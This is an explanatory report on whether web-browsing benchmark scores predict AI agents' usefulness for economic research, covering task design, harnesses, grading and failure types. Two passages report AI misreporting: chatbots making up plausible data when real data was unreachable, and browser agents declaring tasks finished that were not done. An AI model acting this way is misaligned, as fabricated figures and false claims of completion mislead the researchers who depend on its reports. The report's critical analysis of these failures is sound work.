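# Do web benchmark scores predict how useful AI agents are for economic research?

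## What browsing benchmarks measure and what economists do

A web benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that an AI system attempts on websites, with a rule for marking each attempt right or wrong. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems and track progress over time. Most of the tasks resemble everyday errands, like finding an old order in an online shop or posting a message to a forum. Some newer ones deal with economic statistics. For example, the system has to find a country's inflation rate for a given month on the website of its statistics office, and a program compares the figure with a stored answer. Economists already hand parts of their research to AI systems, and they could use benchmark scores to decide which system to use and how far to rely on it. How well the scores guide those decisions depends on how much of an economist's work resembles the tasks, and on whether systems that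 do well on the tasks also do well on the rest of the work.

### Agents, harnesses and browsing tasks

An agent is an AI model that completes a task in steps, using tools such as a browser, a search engine or code. The economist Korinek (2025), in *AI Agents for Economic Research*, describes the loop that agents run. The model receives a request and a list of tools. It writes a line of reasoning and names a tool and its inputs, such as a search phrase. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next step. The loop ends when the model gives an answer instead of naming another tool.

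The harness is the software around the model. It determines what the model sees of a web page (the text, a screenshot, an outline of the buttons and links), which actions it can take and how many steps it gets. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A score therefore measures the combination, even when a leaderboard lists it under the model's name.

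A browsing task is a benchmark item that an agent solves by finding information on websites. Liu and Quan's *EconWebArena* (2025) contains 360 such tasks about economic data, including a question about British consumer price inflation in March 2025. A program checks the agent's answer against a stored reference answer, which is 3.4 for this question. The agent's success rate is the share of tasks marked correct.

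### From WebArena to WebArena-Pro

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *WebArena*, one of the most widely used web benchmarks, from working copies of four kinds of website: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and the back office of an online store. They chose these after sorting about 200 examples from their own browser histories, so the selection reflects how a group of AI researchers spends its time online. They hosted the sites themselves because live websites change their content and block automated visitors, which makes it hard to compare agents over time. Annotators wrote 241 fill-in-the-blank templates, which yielded 812 tasks. Some require finding information, such as the date of a customer's last shampoo order. Others require changing a site, and for many of these a program checks the site's database for the change. The best agent, running on GPT-4, completed 14.41%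 of the tasks, and people completed 78.24%.

Agents have since closed most of that gap. The top score on a leaderboard reprinted in *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) was 33.5% in April 2024 and 35.5% that September. In July 2026, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reported 73.6% for a fairly small model, 4.6 points below the human figure. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, lists one system at 74.3%. The survey treats the recent scores above 70% as results for a model and a specialised harness combined.

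*Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much the harness contributes by giving one model, GPT-5.6-Luna, four different interfaces to the web. The model's success rate on WebArena-Verified, a repaired edition of WebArena, ranged from 26.4% to 67.9%. The lowest-scoring interface stores the cleaned text of web pages as files, and the cleaning tends to remove the buttons and forms that WebArena tasks require. But the same interface came second of the four on WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents collect facts from many sources into a table. An economist assembling a dataset might well prefer it to the two that scored thirty points higher on WebArena-Verified.

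Grading errors also affect benchmark scores. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review every run that the automatic grader had failed, for one model in four settings, on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. In each setting, they found between 9 and 14 tasks that the agent had in fact completed, which added 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points to the score. Because they reviewed only the failures, the corrections could only raise scores. In one configuration, the recorded score fell from 29.70% to 26.06% when the agent was allowed 25 steps instead of 15. The corrected score fell only from 35.15% to 34.55%, so most of the apparent decline came from the grading.

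*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues), released in November 2026, is a harder successor with 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications that imitate services such as Slack, Notion, Figma and Airbnb. The software resets each application before every task. Of the tasks, 96 require work in two or more applications and 79 depend on audio or video. An agent succeeds at a task only if its run passes every item on the task's human-written checklist. OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 share the top score of 62.3%.

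WebArena and WebArena-Pro use different tasks, so the drop from 74% on the first to 62% on the second doesn't show that agents got worse. WebArena-Pro excludes candidate tasks that a trial agent solved at the first attempt, and it has a separate development set of 100 easier tasks. In a plain research harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.0% on the development set and 29.3% on the main set. With another harness, OpenCode, it scored 48.0% on the main set.

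None of the twenty applications in WebArena-Pro provides economic statistics. The closest are a dashboard tool and a personal budgeting program, so the benchmark's scores indicate how well agents operate web software in general.

### The stages of an economic study

Suppose a state raises its minimum wage and an economist wants to know whether the increase reduced employment. The table shows each stage of an empirical project on this hypothetical case, alongside what a browsing task like those in EconWebArena would require at that stage.

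| Stage | In the minimum wage study | In a browsing task |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Decide whose jobs matter, over what period and compared with what | Nothing: the question comes ready-made |
| Finding data | Locate monthly restaurant employment by state | The core of the task |
| Settling definitions | Choose between jobs and people, raw and seasonally adjusted figures | Matching a definition in the question to a label on the page |
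| Cleaning | Reconcile industry codes, handle missing months, merge files | Little beyond units and rounding |
| Choosing a method | Pick comparison states and defend the choice | Nothing |
| Estimating | Compute the effect and its margin of error | Nothing |
| Checking robustness | Repeat with other states, periods and age groups | Nothing |
| Interpreting | Weigh lost jobs against higher pay, ask whether the result would hold elsewhere | Nothing |
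| Reporting | Write the paper, release data and code | One number and a web address |

Some figures make the division concrete. Say restaurants in the state employed 200,000 people before the rise and 198,000 a year later, a fall of 1%. In a neighbouring state that left its minimum wage alone, restaurant employment went from 150,000 to 153,000, a gain of 2%. A common method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the neighbour's change from the state's own:

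(−1%) − (+2%) = −3 percentage points.

An agent that browses well could fetch all four employment figures correctly, but the −3 would still rest on the assumption that restaurant jobs in the two states would have grown at the same rate if the minimum wage had not changed. Identification is economists' term for the argument that a comparison isolates a cause. If the neighbouring state had a tourist boom that year, the estimate would be wrong even with four correct figures, and a browsing score would not reveal the error. The econometrician Medeiros (2026) writes in the lecture slides *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and Natural Language Processing* that AI expands what economists can measure, forecast and simulate, but "does not replace identification, economic theory, or careful validation".

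Browsing tasks cover only one stage of the study well, but an agent that could take over the searching would be valuable even if it did nothing else. A real version of the study might use monthly figures for fifty states over five years, which is 3,000 numbers for a single variable, and many projects need figures that no agency has gathered in one place. Marginal Revolution's *Using agents to build economic datasets* (2026) carries the abstract for a method of assembling such data with agents. The method's developers rank building datasets from primary sources among the costliest tasks in empirical economics.

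Liu and Quan write that their benchmark's tasks mirror typical workflows in applied economics, such as retrieving official price releases for inflation analysis, collecting central bank interest rates for policy evaluation, and accessing trade and labour statistics for empirical research. In each example, the tasks cover getting the data but not the analysis that follows.

### What economists ask agents to do

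Korinek's August 2025 guide sorts the research uses of language models into seven categories: ideation and feedback, writing, background research, coding, data analysis, mathematics, and promoting finished work. He considers agents with tools most valuable for background research and data analysis, where the work needs live information or outside software. His examples include literature reviews, an econometric program built from a plain-English description, and an agent that fetches data series from FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Browsing tasks overlap with background research and the first steps of data analysis.

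Korinek asked ChatGPT, running the o3 model, to draw and analyse the Beveridge curve (the relation between job vacancies and unemployment) for the United States over 25 years. After about seven minutes it returned a chart, an account of six phases from the expansion of the early 2000s to the cooling of 2023–24, and some policy implications. Korinek found the analysis insightful and close to the popular consensus. He also noticed that the chatbot had not reported where its data came from, and he adds that he has more than once seen chatbots make up plausible-looking data when they could not reach the real data. Even a well-written analysis of the Beveridge curve is worthless if its vacancy rates are made up. This risk is the best argument for browsing benchmarks in economics, because a test that requires the right figure from the right website checks for it directly.

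In another of his examples, a schematic run, a user asks for a plot of US unemployment and inflation over the past 20 years. The agent picks one FRED series for each concept, requests both through the database's API without opening a web page, and writes code for the chart. The result is a scatter plot of one variable against the other, with no time axis, so a user who expected two lines over time would have to ask again. The request, like real requests, left the definitions and the presentation open, and the agent chose both itself. Browsing benchmarks deliberately remove this ambiguity because an automatic grader needs a question with a single answer.

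Korinek recommends treating agents as a professor treats a team of research assistants, by planning their work, supervising it and vetting the results in detail. In 2025 he also thought that agents still struggled with economic reasoning at the level of a researcher, but models have improved a great deal since then and that may no longer be true. His advice about vetting matters more for judging what a benchmark score is worth, because the time a researcher spends checking an agent's work reduces the time the agent saves.

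### Content validity and predictive validity

Psychologists who design tests have long distinguished content validity from predictive validity, and *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies their vocabulary to agent benchmarks. Content validity is how well a test's tasks represent the work they are meant to represent, including the parts that are hard to score. Predictive validity is how well the score forecasts a separately measured outcome. For economic research, that outcome is usefulness, which one could measure as hours saved, errors in a finished dataset, or the share of an agent's analyses that an expert would accept.

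Content validity depends on the claim that a score has to support. A set of browsing tasks can be a very good test of looking up published figures, but it is a poor test of empirical economics, since most rows of the table above say "nothing" or close to it. One reason the tasks are so narrow is that benchmark builders who want automatic grading end up choosing lookup questions. According to Anthropic's guide, exact matching works for questions with an objectively correct answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter, whereas standards for "comprehensive" or "well-sourced" research shift with the purpose.

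Browsing benchmarks could still predict how useful an agent is to economists, even though they cover little of economists' work, if the abilities they test improve along with the ones they don't. This is plausible because a new generation of AI models often gets better at browsing, coding and statistics at the same time, so an agent's browsing score might be a fair proxy for its untested skills. But an agent may also be good at one task and poor at another. The interface that came second on WideSearch came last on WebArena-Verified, and those two benchmarks are much closer to each other than either is to econometrics. Finding out whether scores predict usefulness requires measuring both, which evaluators seldom do. Caban cites a review of 84 papers on evaluating agents, of which 83% reported technical performance, 30% included some evaluation centred on human users, and 15% combined the two.

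### Three meanings of "predict"

People who say a benchmark score predicts usefulness may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The weakest sense of "predict" is ranking, meaning that if agent A scores higher than agent B, A is more useful to an economist. That is enough for someone choosing between two products. One could test it by giving several agents both the benchmark and a batch of real research work, then comparing the two rankings. Ranking is less helpful when scores are tied or nearly tied. Codex and Claude Code tied for the highest total score on WebArena-Pro, but Codex did better on communication tasks (81.8% against 72.7%) and Claude Code did better on business operations (57.1% against 49.2%). The full run cost $166 with Codex and $386 with Claude Code. Which is more useful depends on the user's mix of work and budget.

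In a stronger sense, prediction means forecasting how useful an agent will be, for example that an agent scoring 60% will save an economist about ten hours per project. This requires records of how agents with known scores performed in real projects. The score alone is not enough, because it depends on how difficult the benchmark's tasks are. In WebArena-Pro, seven models ran in the same harness on both the easier development set and the main set. Their scores were 23 to 51 points lower on the main set, but the order changed only among the top four.

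The most demanding meaning is forecasting the gain: how much more useful an agent becomes when its score rises from 60% to 80%. A research department deciding whether to pay for an upgrade needs this, and so does a developer deciding what to improve. A rough upper limit comes from the share of the work that browsing takes up. Let *w* be the share of project hours that go into looking up figures, and suppose, generously, that the agent saves lookup time in proportion to its score. Then

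extra hours saved, as a share of the project = *w* × (new score − old score).

The rise from 60% to 80% saves another 4% of the project if *w* is 20%, and 10% if *w* is 50%. The savings are no longer proportional to the score when answers have to be checked. A researcher who cannot tell which fifth of the answers are wrong still has to verify all of them, and may gain next to nothing from the improvement. A later rise from 98% to 99.9% might be worth far more than the earlier twenty points, because it could make it reasonable to stop checking each figure.

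How much more useful an agent becomes when its score rises also depends on what raised the score. When Kim and colleagues moved one model from the worst of their interfaces to the best, its success rate on WebArena-Verified rose by 41.5 points, but there is no reason to think the model got better at choosing comparison states for a minimum wage study. A new model that raised the score as much would probably also be better at statistics and coding. Scores and usefulness could therefore be strongly correlated across successive generations of models, even if tuning a harness to the benchmark makes an agent almost no more useful. Measuring the gain in usefulness directly would require giving comparable researchers either the older or the newer agent for the same kind of project and comparing how much they get done.

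## How the tasks are chosen

Liu and Quan had language models write candidate tasks for their benchmark of economists' data work, rather than drawing tasks from a record of what economists look up. They gave one prompt to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each model wrote 50 candidates. Liu and Quan reviewed the 200 candidates by hand and kept 120, revising them as they went. They then made two variants of each, which brought the total to 360.

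### From 200 candidates to 360 tasks

The prompt called for concise questions about economic matters, each with a single verifiable answer. The models had to use fixed dates no later than April 2025 and avoid words like "latest". Every task had to name a website and require several browser actions, and each of a model's 50 tasks had to use a different site. This last rule helps to explain why the benchmark's 360 tasks cover 82 websites, an average of fewer than five tasks per site. It also means that the initial sites were ones that language models associate with economics. The list includes Eurostat and the World Bank, but also Harvard Business School and US Citizenship and Immigration Services. More than 30 of the 82 sites belong to American organisations.

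Liu and Quan rejected 80 candidate tasks for being vague, redundant or dependent on subjective interpretation, but they don't say how many failed on each criterion. These criteria exclude questions such as whether the British labour market was tight in March 2025, which economists are often paid to answer, but allow a question about that month's unemployment rate.

They also dropped tasks that needed a subscription. This matters little to a macroeconomist who works with official statistics, but someone who studies banks or individual firms may depend on commercial databases. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *LiveSearch* that finance professionals frame their questions around the data fields and definitions in such databases, so benchmarks built from the open web tend to underrepresent these professionals' needs.

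Non-English websites were also excluded, and agents start on the English version of sites that have several languages. Testing only in English can hide large differences between agents. *FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 AI models and products on financial questions in English and Chinese. Grok 4 came first on the questions about global markets. ByteDance's DouBao came first on those about Greater China, where every system scored more than 34 percentage points below human experts.

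Finally, every answer had to be a single number. This excludes explanations, lists and whole time series. It also excludes the answer "no such figure exists", which a researcher sometimes needs to hear. Korinek complained that chatbots made up plausible data when they could not reach the real data. When every question has an answer, an agent never gets credit for admitting that it found nothing.

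The variants change the date, the country or the indicator. One task concerns Slovakia's inflation rate in January 2025, and its variants concern Hungary's in February and Portugal's in March. All three have the same source and take much the same steps to solve, so an agent that can solve one can probably solve the others. If agents always passed or failed all three together, the 360 tasks would carry no more information than 120.

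### The federal funds rate on 10 January 2025

The prompt included the instruction "Avoid simple fact lookups (e.g., a price or rate on a date)", with an exception for lookups that serve a broader practical objective. Yet one of the four tasks that Liu and Quan print as representative is to find the effective federal funds rate on 10 January 2025, as reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The question mentions no broader objective. The models may not have followed the instruction, or the objective may have been lost in the revision. The prompt's other requirements also made lookups the easiest tasks to write.

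The federal funds rate is what banks and a few other institutions charge each other for overnight loans of reserves. The effective rate is the median rate on the day's loans, weighted by loan size. The agent starts on the New York Fed's home page, finds the page for the effective rate and looks up 10 January. It returns the value, 4.33, and the page's address.

Now suppose an economist wants to know whether interest rates were holding back the American economy in early 2025. The same figure might be useful, but only after several decisions:

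- **Which rate?** The Federal Reserve's target on that day was a range, from 4.25% to 4.50%. The effective rate lies inside it. For a study of mortgages or business investment, a longer-term rate might be more relevant than either.
- **Which period?** Inflation and employment figures are monthly, so the economist needs a monthly interest rate to set beside them. In September 2024, the effective rate was 5.33% for 18 days and 4.83% for the remaining 12. The monthly average is (18 × 5.33 + 12 × 4.83) / 30 = 5.13%, while the month-end figure is 4.83%.
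- **Adjusted for inflation?** What matters to borrowers is the real rate, which is roughly the interest rate minus expected inflation. If expected inflation is 3%, the real rate is about 1.3%. If it is 2.5%, the real rate is about 1.8%. Surveys and bond prices give different values for expected inflation.
- **High compared with what?** A rate holds back the economy if it is above the neutral rate, at which policy neither stimulates nor slows activity. Nobody can observe the neutral rate, and economists disagree about how to estimate it.
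- **Cause or response?** The Federal Reserve raises rates when it expects the economy to run hot. A simple comparison of rates and growth therefore mixes the effect of policy with the reasons for it.

The wording of the task specifies the rate and period, and the remaining questions never come up. Even the date matters little, because the rate had not moved. The two variants concern 14 February and 6 March 2025, and the reference answer to both is again 4.33, so an agent could read the wrong day's figure and still pass all three tasks. Among the first 33 sets of three in the published dataset, six contain a repeated answer, mostly because a central bank left its policy rate unchanged.

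### How many tasks need a calculation

The dataset lists the tasks alphabetically by website, and the first 100 run from Amazon to the Frankfurt Stock Exchange. None requires the agent to compare two figures or to calculate anything beyond rounding and converting units. Sixteen concern an inflation rate, a growth rate or some other change over time, which the publisher has already calculated. For example, China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes the annual growth of car manufacturing needed for one task.

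Some of the tasks about policy rates come closest to requiring reasoning. The Bank of England's page, for example, lists the dates on which its rate changed. To give the rate for 20 January 2025, an agent has to find the last change before that date, in November 2024, and infer that the rate set then still applied.

Because of the alphabetical order, these 100 tasks include none from the labour, energy, trade or health categories. But the examples that Liu and Quan describe from later in the list are similar: US imports in January 2025, the price of a barrel of oil on 10 March, and Egypt's merchandise exports in 2024. Liu and Quan say that their benchmark requires economic reasoning as well as browsing. The tasks do require browsing, but little of their difficulty comes from economics. Finding a figure on an unfamiliar statistical website can still be hard. The best agent in Liu and Quan's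 May 2025 tests completed 46.9% of the tasks, while people completed 93.3%.

### What the overall average weights

The overall success rate counts every task equally, so each category influences it in proportion to its number of tasks.

| Category | Tasks | Share of the total | Examples of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 138 | 38.3% | Eurostat, US Census Bureau, International Monetary Fund |
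| Banking | 60 | 16.7% | Federal Reserve, European Central Bank |
| Markets | 60 | 16.7% | Nasdaq, London Stock Exchange |
| Labor | 24 | 6.7% | US Bureau of Labor Statistics, International Labour Organization |
| Finance | 21 | 5.8% | Vanguard, Amazon's investor pages |
| Energy | 18 | 5.0% | US Energy Information Administration, OPEC |
| Real estate | 15 | 4.2% | National Association of Realtors, CBRE |
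| Trade | 12 | 3.3% | World Trade Organization, UN Comtrade |
| Education | 6 | 1.7% | College Board, Harvard Business School |
| Health | 6 | 1.7% | US Medicare, Kaiser Family Foundation |

If an agent improves by ten percentage points on government websites, its overall score rises by 3.8 points, but the same improvement on labour websites raises it by only 0.7. An economist who studies wages could easily pick the wrong agent by relying on the overall score, since success rates can differ widely between categories. The best agent in Liu and Quan's tests scored 57.2% on government sites and 20.8% on labour sites.

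Looking only at the labour score wouldn't fully solve this, because Liu and Quan sorted the tasks by publisher rather than by subject. Three tasks about the US unemployment rate count as banking because the figures come from FRED, which a Federal Reserve bank runs. Three tasks about euro area inflation also count as banking because they use the European Central Bank's website. The categories are a better guide to which kinds of website an agent can handle than to which fields of economics it can help with.

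The weights depend on which websites the four models proposed and which candidates passed the review, so they don't reflect how often economists use each kind of source.

### Questions written by finance professionals

Hu and colleagues, most of whom work at ByteDance, had 50 finance experts write the questions for FinSearchComp and 20 senior experts settle disagreements. All had advanced degrees in finance and experience in the industry. After one expert wrote a question and its answer, one or two others solved it without seeing that answer. If their answers differed, a senior expert revised or rejected the question. The 635 questions took about 240 hours of expert time, or 23 minutes each.

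The questions fall into three tiers. The table gives an example of each, with scores from August 2025 on the global half of the benchmark. The human scores come from 50 other finance experts, who could use search tools.

| Tier | Example | Grok 4 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sensitive data | IBM's latest closing share price | 87.3% | 100% |
| Simple historical lookup | Starbucks' total assets on 27 September 2020 | 68.1% | 73.3% |
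| Complex historical investigation | The month between January 2010 and April 2025 in which the S&P 500 rose most | 51.2% | 51.4% |

Unlike the Starbucks question, the S&P 500 question could not have come from EconWebArena, because working it out from the data means calculating 184 monthly changes and finding the largest, a 12.68% rise in April 2020. Grok 4 did about as well as the experts on these harder questions, but the experts matched the reference answer only about half the time. This suggests that such questions are laborious, or that some of the reference answers are open to argument even after the blind checks.

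Results in *FinSearchComp* suggest that success at lookups doesn't necessarily carry over to harder work. Hu and colleagues tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own website and on Tencent's YuanBao, which gives it a plugin for financial data. Averaged over the global and Chinese questions, the model scored 69.2% with the plugin and 37.3% without it on time-sensitive data such as current prices. The scores were 40.3% and 35.2% on simple historical lookups, and 13.9% and 14.0% on complex investigations. The platforms may differ in other ways, but the plugin apparently didn't help with questions that required analysis.

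Those scores are of little use for judging the agents of late 2026, although developers have kept using the benchmark. *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), which covers one of ByteDance's own models, includes it among the tests. More recently, Wang and colleagues gave six current models questions about companies, funds and economic series, each with a single value as its answer. With ordinary web search, the models answered between 70.9% and 76.7% of the questions correctly.

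*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) contains 537 questions from experts at banks, hedge funds and private equity firms. The answers are in reports American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. For each question, the expert supplied an answer, the source documents and a step-by-step solution, and a second expert checked the work.

The experts' 537 questions include 199 (37%) that involve simple retrieval, such as finding Salesforce's revenue in one quarter or a description of Microsoft's business. Another 83 need straightforward calculations. The 114 questions (21%) rated as hard cover trends, financial modelling and market analysis. *FinNextAssist* (2026), which presents an AI assistant for financial research, says the benchmark emphasizes precise retrieval and number extraction more than a rival test built around whole company reports does.

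The hard questions do bring back some of the judgement that EconWebArena leaves out. One is about how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions at the end of 2024, counting its cash, its short-term investments and borrowing of up to twice its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). The wording leaves open whether to deduct what the company already owes. Take a hypothetical firm with $100 billion in cash and investments, EBITDA of $120 billion and existing debt of $60 billion. It could spend

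100 + 2 × 120 = $340 billion

if existing debt doesn't count against the limit, and $280 billion if it does. An analyst would have to choose and say why.

Bigeard and colleagues gave the average score for each of the nine question types equal weight, so that the many retrieval questions, which often need fewer steps, would not dominate. On this measure, OpenAI's o3 led Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode by 46.8% to 45.9%. If every question had counted equally, as in EconWebArena, Claude would have led by 52.0% to 51.4%. Both gaps are within the margin of error, but the reversal shows that a choice between two close competitors can depend on the mix of tasks.

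Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, owns the benchmark. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score on *Finance Agent v1.1*, 64.37%, and models still did best on simple retrieval. That leaderboard may not be strictly comparable with the 2025 results, because those covered all 537 questions and the public leaderboard was set up to use only the 337 that the company keeps private. Vals AI released *Finance Agent v2* on 12 May 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on it and cost less to run than the top Claude models.

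Experts wrote the questions in these two benchmarks, which makes them more varied than EconWebArena, but there is still pressure to choose questions with settled answers. Hu and colleagues told their experts to avoid measures that institutions calculate differently, to state the definition in the question and, where possible, to avoid data prone to revision. These rules are sensible for a test, but they also remove some of the decisions that give analysts the most trouble.

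### The case for narrow tasks

Lookups deserve testing because they take a lot of time. In a 2017 report cited by Bigeard and colleagues, the accounting firm PwC said that junior finance staff sometimes spend up to 40% of the week gathering data. If data gathering took up the same share of an economist's project, the formula in the previous section implies that an agent that improved from 60% to 80% could save at most another 8% of the project's hours. Lookups also need to be accurate. In the minimum wage study with 3,000 employment figures, an agent that was right 98% of the time would leave 60 wrong numbers for someone to find.

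Narrow tasks also take little work to mark. A few lines of code can check whether an answer contains 4.33, with the same result every time. Wang and colleagues stored a small program with each question instead of a fixed answer. The program runs again every day to fetch the correct value from a professional data service, without any person or language model involved. They point out that other financial benchmarks have needed hundreds of hours of expert work. *FinFIRST* (2026), with only 123 tasks, drew on more than 50 finance experts.

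A broader question is harder to mark fairly. The Finance Agent Benchmark includes one about how gross profit per car at Carvana, an online car dealer, changed between 2019 and 2024. The expert's answer is that it rose from $2,852 to $7,196, or 20.3% a year, because of greater efficiency and new products such as loan fees. A language model marks an agent's answer against five points, two of which are these reasons. An agent that gave only the two figures and the growth rate would fail, although the question doesn't ask why profits rose. An economist might also doubt the reasons, since nothing in the exercise tests whether they caused the increase.

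Failures on narrow tasks are also easier to diagnose. A wrong interest rate usually means the agent didn't reach the right page or misread it. A wrong figure for Amazon's spending power could come from a missed number, an arithmetic error or a defensible interpretation of "leverage" that the expert didn't share.

These are good arguments for questions with a single checkable answer, but such questions can require more than a lookup. FinSearchComp's question about the S&P 500 is quick to mark but takes a good deal of work to answer. EconWebArena could have included something similar with almost no extra work. Two of its tasks are to find how many dollars and how many pounds a euro bought on 14 February 2025 (1.0478 and 0.83215). A third could have been to work out how many dollars a pound bought at those rates, which is 1.0478 / 0.83215 = 1.2591. A choice like the one between two measures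 of expected inflation can't be marked against a stored number, because the better answer depends on the study.

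## How agents carry out the tasks and where they fail

One EconWebArena task is to find the closing value of the CAC 40, the main French share index, on 28 January 2025. The agent starts on the home page of Euronext, which runs the Paris stock exchange. In Liu and Quan's test with o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, the agent reached the index's page by step 2 but didn't find the historical data until step 20. It set the date at step 21 and gave the right value at step 23, having needed almost no knowledge of economics along the way.

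### From home page to answer

The harness combines two open-source tools. BrowserGym carries out the model's commands in a real browser, and AgentLab writes the prompt the model receives at each step. The prompt includes a screenshot and the page's accessibility tree, which browsers produce for screen readers. The tree outlines the page's text, links, buttons and input fields. The prompt also lists each element's position, the last error message and all of the agent's previous actions and reasoning.

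The model then chooses one action. It can click, type, scroll, pick from a drop-down menu, switch tabs, go back or enter a web address. It can identify its target by the label in the accessibility tree or by its position on the screen. Using the position helps with charts and other elements that the tree describes badly. No action runs code, so the agent can't write a script to fetch a data series, whereas Korinek's example agent did this for unemployment and inflation.

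A run ends when the agent sends its answer or has used 30 steps. The answer must contain the exact number and a web address on the required domain. For example, in one task, the agent must find the value of American imports of commercial services in 2024, in billions of dollars, according to the World Trade Organization (WTO). It has to return 786.6 and an address containing "wto.org". An answer of 787 fails, and so does 786.6 with a link to a newspaper. There is no partial credit, so an agent that finds the right table but misreads one digit scores zero.

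### Scores from May 2025

Liu and Quan ran eight models in the last week of May 2025, once each.

| | Success rate | Tasks solved (of 360) | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | 336 | – |
| o4-mini | 46.9% | 169 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.6% | 139 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.9% | 115 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1% | 112 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27.5% | 99 | 8.7 |
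| GPT-4o | 26.9% | 97 | 7.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.9% | 68 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3% | 37 | 8.7 |

The human score comes from Liu and Quan themselves, who divided the tasks so that each attempted only ones they hadn't seen. It shows that someone with an ordinary browser can do nearly all the tasks. It is weaker evidence of how well other economists would do, because Liu and Quan had designed the question format and vetted the sources.

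The results by category suggest that agents fail on some websites whatever the question. Six of the eight models solved none of the 15 real estate tasks, and o4-mini, the best, solved two. People solved 14. On the 24 labour tasks, o4-mini solved five and GPT-4.1 none, while people solved 22. House prices and employment figures are no harder to understand than the national accounts or inflation figures on government sites, where the models did best. The agents probably failed because the real estate and labour sites block them or are awkward to use, although Liu and Quan don't break down the causes of failure by category.

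### The 64 failures

Liu and Quan sorted o4-mini's 64 failures on the 120 original tasks, excluding the variants, into five types. The counts below are theirs, and the last column is this report's judgement, based on their descriptions and examples.

| Type of failure | Number | Would more economic knowledge have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Access: the site blocked the agent or didn't load | 16 | No |
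| Data extraction: the agent reached the right page but didn't get the right value | 16 | Sometimes, if the page shows several similar figures |
| Navigation: the agent never found the right page | 15 | Sometimes, if it is unclear which publication has the figure |
| Visual understanding: the agent couldn't read a chart or diagram | 9 | Rarely |
| Interaction: the agent couldn't operate a menu or form | 8 | No |

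Of the 64 failures, 33 were access, visual or interaction failures, which have little to do with economics. The other 31 are harder to classify, but the two that Liu and Quan illustrate in detail also look like problems with using the browser. In one, the agent had to find the value of M2, a broad measure of the American money supply, for 1 February 2025 on FRED. It searched for M2, opened the correct series at step 2 and switched to a table at step 6. It was still scrolling towards the right date at step 19, and it never got the value. Liu and Quan count this as a data extraction error, but the agent had already done the economic part of the task, which was choosing the series.

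The other task was to find the trading volume on "Consolidated Tape A", which covers shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange, for 14 March 2025. The agent searched the exchange's site for the term and opened the market reports page at step 7. It then went through menus and search results and returned to the same page at step 28. Even someone who knew exactly what Tape A was would have had to find the report.

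The agent struggled with charts and forms even when it was close to finding the figure. At step 4 it had a daily chart of American crude oil prices open, but couldn't get the value for 10 March from it. It then tried to request the figure directly from the Energy Information Administration's database, but the request was refused. It tried a table next and couldn't get the figure there either. On the WTO's statistics site, it failed to select Egypt's merchandise exports from a nested list of checkboxes.

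Later runs on the same tasks provide clearer examples of economic mistakes. *EconSkills* (Quan and Liu, 2026) describes agents that reached the relevant page but read the wrong unit, date or series. One problem was distinguishing a share's closing price from its adjusted close, which accounts for later dividends. If a share closes at $100 and the company then pays a $2 dividend, data providers typically reduce the earlier price to about $98 so that the series reflects what investors earned. Both figures are correct, and a website may print them side by side. Calculating returns from the unadjusted price would leave out the dividend.

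The benchmark penalises an agent equally for failing to open a site and for taking the wrong series, but the second failure is harder for a researcher to notice. A site that won't open leaves a gap in the spreadsheet that somebody fills, while the wrong series leaves a plausible number that may survive into the published results. Two agents that both score 47% could therefore need quite different amounts of checking.

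Browser problems aren't always so visible. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, ran 519 tasks on seven websites, once normally and once with a fault that a competent user could work around. The faults included slow responses, decoy records and a "Saved" message when the site had saved nothing. They lowered the pass rates of six agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points, and that of people on their first attempt by 10 points. In 75% of the agents' failures, the agent declared the run finished although it had not made a required change. These tasks involved changing records rather than looking up figures, so the percentages may not apply to looking up economic data. But the models included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much newer than o4-mini, and they still often stopped without checking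 that they had succeeded.

### Websites that turn agents away

o4-mini solved 56 of the 120 original tasks, or 47%. Excluding the 16 tasks that failed because of access problems, it solved 56 of 104, or 54%. The lower figure is more useful to an economist who runs the agent overnight without supervision, but the higher one is more useful to an economist who is at the desk and can open a blocked page and save a copy for the agent.

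Evaluators don't agree on how to count such failures. Location can also affect results, because sites show different content or consent banners in different countries. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) examined eleven published results on WebVoyager, a benchmark of everyday tasks on 15 live sites. CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors) counted as the agent's failures in three of those results, and their treatment in the other eight is unknown. The paper's own version of the benchmark lets a person solve a CAPTCHA and allows a second attempt after an outage, but not after a mistake by the agent. OpenAI's Operator scored 68.6% on that version, against the 87% OpenAI reported on the original. The revised benchmark also has harder tasks and stricter rules, so the gap has several possible causes.

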